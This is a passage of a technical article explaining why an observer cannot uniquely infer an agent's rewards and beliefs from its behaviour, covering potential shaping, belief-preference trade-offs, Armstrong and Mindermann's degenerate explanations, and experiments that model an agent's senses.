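| The agent is curious and thinks the window 90% reliable | 0.368 | 1 | 1.38 | 0.80 |
| The agent is curious and thinks the window 80% reliable | 0.193 | 1 | 0.50 | 0.62 |
| As in the second row, but with a precision of 2 | 0.368 | 2 | 1.61 | 0.83 |

The first two rows are the MaxEnt IRL and active inference estimates from the last section. The other two show that active inference gives the true answer only if the observer also knows the agent's beliefs and precision. If the agent expects to learn less at the window, it has less reason to go there, so a weaker preference for light is enough to explain its visits to the lamp.

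More first looks can't show which row is correct, because every row fits the record perfectly. Second looks can help because the agent's belief is different after light and after dark, so each case gives the observer a new equation with the same unknowns.

| Inferred P̃(light) | Predicted return to the window after light | Predicted return after dark |
|---|---|---|
| 0.39 | 49% | 56% |
| 0.80 | 58% | 36% |
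| 0.62 | 53% | 48% |
| 0.83 | 66% | 20% |

Some explanations, however, make the same predictions for every look. For example, an agent with a precision of 2, a P̃(light) of 0.67 and half the usual weight on information behaves just like the original agent. Both parts of its score are half as large, but its doubled precision cancels the difference. Standard active inference excludes this agent by fixing the weight on information at 1, which in effect measures preferences in nats of information. MaxEnt IRL has no such unit, so it cannot separate the precision from the size of the rewards.

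### Immediate reward or later reward

Looking doesn't change the hidden state in this example. Where actions have lasting effects, an observer also has to decide whether an action is attractive for its immediate reward or for what it leads to. Suppose an agent lives in two rooms, A and B, and at each step it stays or moves with equal probability. It sees which room it is in, its precision is 1 and its discount factor is 0.9. Perhaps it gets no reward anywhere. But these rewards would lead to exactly the same behaviour:

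| | Stay | Move |
|---|---|---|
| In A | 0.31 | 9.31 |
| In B | −0.69 | −9.69 |

Moving out of A earns 9 more now than staying. But with these rewards, A has a value of 10 and B a value of 0, so moving also loses the agent 0.9 × 10 = 9 in later reward, and the two options tie. They also tie in B, where moving earns 9 less now but 9 more later.

Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, derived every reward that fits a given softmax policy, for an observer who knows the environment, the precision and the discount factor:

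R(s, a) = (1/β) ln π(a | s) + V(s) − γ Σ T(s, a, s′) V(s′).

Any function of the state can be chosen as V, and it then becomes the agent's value function. The table uses V(A) = 10 and V(B) = 0, while setting V to 6.93 in both rooms makes the reward zero everywhere. With n states and k actions, there are nk unknown rewards. The policy determines only n(k − 1) independent numbers, because the probabilities in each state add up to one, so one number per state remains free.

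This is still an improvement on a strict maximiser, for which the zero reward makes every policy optimal. A softmax agent with no reward chooses at random, so the zero reward can't explain any agent that favours one action over another.

Ng, Harada and Russell had already studied changes of this form in 1999. As Cao and colleagues recount, they showed that the reward

R′(s, a, s′) = R(s, a, s′) + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

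has the same optimal policies as R in every environment, whatever function Φ is. This change is called *potential shaping*. The amount that Φ adds when the agent enters a state is the amount it subtracts at the next step, so over a whole path only the Φ of the starting state remains, and the agent can't affect that. Any two rewards that satisfy Cao and colleagues' formula differ by such a term, averaged over the next state.

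*Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022) defines a further change, which redistributes each action's reward among its possible results while keeping the average the same. If rewards could depend on the place as well as the observation, an observer could add 3 to the reward for light at the lamp and subtract 7 from the reward for dark there. Since 0.7 × 3 = 0.3 × 7, the lamp's average reward would stay the same, and so would the agent's choices.

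Skalse and colleagues' main idea is that ambiguity is harmless for a given purpose if all the rewards that fit the data lead to the same result. Any of the four answers above would work for predicting first looks. To decide whether to leave the lamp on, the robot needs to know only whether the agent prefers light, so 0.62 and 0.83 would work as well as 0.80, but 0.39 would not. Skalse and colleagues also point out that if an object leaves the reward ambiguous, anything computed from that object leaves it at least as ambiguous. The feature counts that MaxEnt IRL matches are computed from the policy, so they can't distinguish between rewards that produce the same policy.

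### Trading beliefs against preferences

These results apply to agents that see the state and know how their environment works. Otherwise the observer has to infer beliefs as well as preferences, and the two can substitute for each other. Suppose two walkers are deciding whether to take a coat:

| | Anna | Ben |
|---|---|---|
| Believed probability of rain | 0.2 | 0.8 |
| Benefit of the coat if it rains | 10 | 2.5 |
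| Benefit of the coat if it stays dry | −1 | −4 |
| Expected benefit | 1.2 | 1.2 |

Anna thinks rain is unlikely but hates getting wet. Ben expects rain, minds it less, and dislikes carrying a coat when it stays dry. Carrying a coat has the same expected benefit for both of them because only the product of probability and benefit matters. If both always take the better option, they will also make the same choice after any weather forecast whose reliability they agree on, because Bayes' rule multiplies their probabilities of rain by the same likelihood, and likewise their probabilities of dry weather.

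This exchange is the basis for active inference's use of the *complete class theorem*, which goes back to the statistician Abraham Wald. A decision rule is *admissible* if no other rule does at least as well in every state of the world and better in some. According to the theorem, as Friston and colleagues cite it in their paper on value, every admissible rule is the best rule for at least one pair of prior beliefs and cost function. The theorem holds only under certain conditions. For example, the version for statistical estimation in *Towards Machine Wald* (2015) requires a convex loss function and a compact set of possible decisions.

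Friston and colleagues cite the theorem to support replacing cost functions with priors. In the example, we could assume that Anna has the same benefits as Ben and explain her behaviour by a belief that rain has a probability of 0.8. *Canonical neural networks perform active inference* applies the same reasoning to neural networks. If a network minimises a cost function, the theorem guarantees that there is a generative model and prior beliefs under which its activity counts as Bayesian inference. The paper concludes that such networks implicitly perform active inference.

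But we could explain Ben's behaviour equally well by giving him Anna's belief and changing his benefits. The theorem guarantees that some pair of beliefs and benefits fits the behaviour, and Friston and colleagues acknowledge that the pair is not necessarily unique. A modeller can therefore write preferences as priors, even if this attributes to Anna an expectation of rain that she would not recognise. But an observer cannot use the theorem to tell how much of a person's behaviour comes from what they expect and how much from what they want.

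A softmax agent's choices reveal slightly more than a maximiser's. Suppose Anna and Ben follow the softmax rule with a precision of 1, and hear a forecast of rain that is right four times in five. Anna's belief in rain rises to 0.5 and her expected benefit to 4.5. Ben's belief rises to 0.94, but his expected benefit rises only to 2.1. Anna takes her coat 99 per cent of the time, and Ben takes his 89 per cent of the time. The observer can tell them apart, but only by assuming that their inconsistency follows the softmax rule exactly.

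### Preferences or irrationality

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, drop even that assumption. They describe a person by a reward and a *planner*, which turns the reward into a policy and includes all the person's biases. For any policy and any reward, some planner turns that reward into that policy. So if nothing restricts the planner, even complete knowledge of a person's behaviour cannot rule out any reward.

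Scientists often deal with such problems by preferring the simplest explanation. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces an explanation, and show that this doesn't help. They consider three degenerate explanations of any policy:

- The person has no preferences and simply follows the policy.
- The person gets a reward for each action the policy prescribes, and always takes the action with the highest immediate reward.
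- The person gets a penalty for each of those actions, and always takes the action with the lowest immediate reward.

Any full explanation includes a planner and a reward, and applying the planner to the reward gives the policy. A program that contains the explanation therefore can't be much shorter than the shortest program for the policy itself. The degenerate explanations add only a few instructions to that shortest program, so they are among the simplest. This remains true when goals summarise behaviour concisely, as they often do, because a degenerate explanation can use the same summary to generate the policy.

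If a planner and a reward explain someone's behaviour, the opposite reward also explains it when paired with a planner that reverses the sign of every reward. An agent that prefers dark to light, dislikes information and favours the option with the worse score would make the same choice as the window-and-lamp agent on every look. In the softmax rule, this agent has a precision of −1. Methods based on softmax exclude it by requiring a positive precision, which means assuming that people tend to do what is good by their own standards.

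Observing the agent in more environments doesn't help, because the reversed agent would imitate the original one in all of them. Armstrong and Mindermann also apply an earlier theorem on corrupted rewards to a machine designed to help. They show that, whatever the machine does, its loss is at least half of the worst possible under some reward it can't rule out.

The argument depends on the programming language used to measure program length, and one could design a language in which the true explanation is the shortest. Armstrong and Mindermann assume a language that can express operations such as reversing a sign in a few instructions. They also conjecture, but do not prove, that sensible explanations are more complex than degenerate ones, because a sensible explanation has to describe people's biases in detail. In one experiment, for example, thinking about the last digits of their social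 security number changed what people would pay for goods, and the effect seemed to be stronger for chocolate than for wine. The reversed explanation is a more serious problem because it doesn't depend on this conjecture and a machine that accepted it would work against the person.

People often agree when they judge each other's aims and mistakes. Armstrong and Mindermann infer that people share assumptions about which goals are likely and what counts as roughly rational, and that they could not have learned these *normative assumptions* from behaviour alone. For example, most people don't conclude from a failed exam that the student wanted to fail.

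### Watching the agent in several environments

Once the observer has assumed a planner, watching the agent in more environments can reveal a great deal about its reward. Cao and colleagues proved that a softmax agent's behaviour under two discount factors, or in two sufficiently different environments, determines its reward up to a constant. In the two-room example, the observer could jam the door so that an agent in A stays there whatever it does. An agent with no rewards would still try the door half the time, while one with the rewards in the table would try it almost every time, because the attempt alone earns 9 more than staying.

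This works only if the reward is attached to the action. If the agent is rewarded for actually moving from A to B, trying a jammed door earns no more than staying, and the two agents again behave alike. No change of layout could distinguish them, because potential shaping has no effect on behaviour in any environment with the same discount factor. Active inference avoids this particular ambiguity by attaching fixed preferences to observations or states rather than to transitions between them. In the two-room example, only equal preferences for A and B would then explain the random moves.

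A deadline can serve the same purpose as a second environment. At the last step, the agent has no later choices to consider, so its choice reveals the immediate rewards if the observer knows what each final state is worth. Earlier choices then show how much it values the future. Cao and colleagues give conditions under which behaviour with a deadline determines a reward that stays the same over time.

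All of these methods assume that the agent keeps the same reward and understands each environment, and that the observer knows the agent's precision. The environments must also differ substantially, because if they are nearly alike, small errors in the recorded frequencies lead to large errors in the inferred reward.

For the window-and-lamp agent, a useful second environment would offer a choice between a place that is always light and one that is always dark, where the log odds of choosing light are βr = 1.39. An observer who knows that the precision is 1 can calculate the preference from this figure without knowing what the agent believes about the window. If the precision is unknown, the observer still can't determine the preference from first looks, because an agent with a precision of 2, a P̃(light) of 0.67 and a belief that the window is 79 per cent reliable would behave the same way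 as this one in both environments.

### Measuring beliefs and modelling the senses

An experimenter can also try to measure beliefs separately by asking the agent, after it sees light at the window, how likely L is. An answer of 0.9 would support the second row of the first table, and 0.8 would support the third. This assumes that the answer depends only on what the agent believes, but someone who hopes for L may overstate its probability.

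Daunizeau, den Ouden and colleagues (2010), in *Observing the Observer (I)*, provide a statistical framework for such experiments. They separate a person's *perceptual model*, which turns sensory input into beliefs, from a *response model*, which predicts what the person does with those beliefs. The responses can include brain activity as well as choices, giving the experimenter a second source of evidence about beliefs. *Identifiability of Bayesian models of perception* works out when behaviour alone can reveal a person's prior, likelihood and loss function, to help researchers design experiments. Most work on learning rewards doesn't attempt this separation. According to Jarrett and colleagues, nearly all of it assumes that demonstrators are ideal or close to ideal.

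Straub and colleagues modelled the agent's senses. Their method uses only the agent's movements, not its observations or control signals. It keeps a probability distribution over what the agent might believe, updates it after each movement, and uses it to predict the next one. It then fits the costs and noise levels by maximum likelihood. To make this computable, the method treats the motion as locally linear and the uncertainty as Gaussian.

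They tested the method on four tasks: reaching with a two-jointed arm, walking to a target, swinging up a pendulum, and balancing a pole on a cart. Each task had four unknown parameters: the cost of effort, the cost of speed at the end, and the amounts of motor and sensory noise. For each task, they drew 100 sets of parameter values and simulated 50 movements with each set. The baseline was a maximum causal entropy method that doesn't model what the agent can't see.

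| Median error, as a multiple of the true value | With a model of the senses | Baseline |
|---|---|---|
| Reaching | 0.11 | 0.93 |
| Walking to a target | 0.31 | 1.99 |
| Pendulum | 0.12 | 2.21 |
| Pole on a cart | 0.41 | 3.82 |

The baseline had to work with estimated control signals, but in the reaching task it still got the noise levels wrong when given the true control signals. All the data, including those for reaching and walking, came from simulated agents. The results therefore show that the method can recover the unknowns when its assumptions hold, but not yet that people satisfy those assumptions.

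A fifth test addressed the ambiguity in the window-and-lamp example more directly. An agent had to reach a target in a room with a light on one side, and it sensed its position less accurately the further it was from the light. It went to the light first, although this took it away from the target. An observer could explain the detour by poor eyesight or by a liking for the light. The simulated agent had no such liking, and Straub and colleagues' method correctly attributed the detour to sensory noise, while the baseline inferred a desire to be on the lit side.

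Results were more mixed across 100 other settings. The two methods estimated the liking for light about equally well. The baseline located the target more accurately but failed completely to estimate the sensory noise. The liking is hard to infer from movement partly because an agent that already visits the light to see better hardly changes its path if it also likes being there.

This agent seeks information only because it helps to reach the target. The test therefore distinguishes an agent that goes to the light for useful information from one that likes the light itself. It does not distinguish the usefulness of information from the extra value that expected free energy places on it. The method also assumes that the observer knows the form of the agent's senses, movements and costs, and must estimate only a few numbers. Straub and colleagues expect ambiguous solutions to become a problem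 as the number of unknowns grows.

### Assuming that the agent is roughly right

Outside the laboratory, an observer often can't measure beliefs or change the environment. Wei and colleagues describe the preferences and beliefs in their car-following model as "fundamentally unidentifiable" from drivers' actions, so they favoured models in which drivers predict traffic well. In the window-and-lamp example, every assumed reliability fits the first looks equally well if paired with a suitable preference. An observer who knows the true reliability and favours accurate beliefs even slightly will therefore infer an accurate belief, because the choices provide no evidence against it.

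The assumption is reasonable for experienced drivers in ordinary traffic, who get constant feedback, but riskier for rare events and for beliefs that people never get to test. Suppose the agent prefers light, with a P̃(light) of 0.8, but wrongly thinks the window is only 80 per cent reliable. It then chooses the window 47.9 per cent of the time, and an observer who assumes the agent knows the true reliability infers a P̃(light) of 0.91.

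Skalse and Abate (2022) write in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that the standard models of behaviour are well known to be wrong in most applications, and ask how much of the error an observer has to remove. In this case, the false assumption exaggerates the agent's preference but gets its direction right. The original agent chooses the window 52.3 per cent of the time, so the equation would imply a preference for the dark only if an observer assumed a reliability below about 71 per cent.
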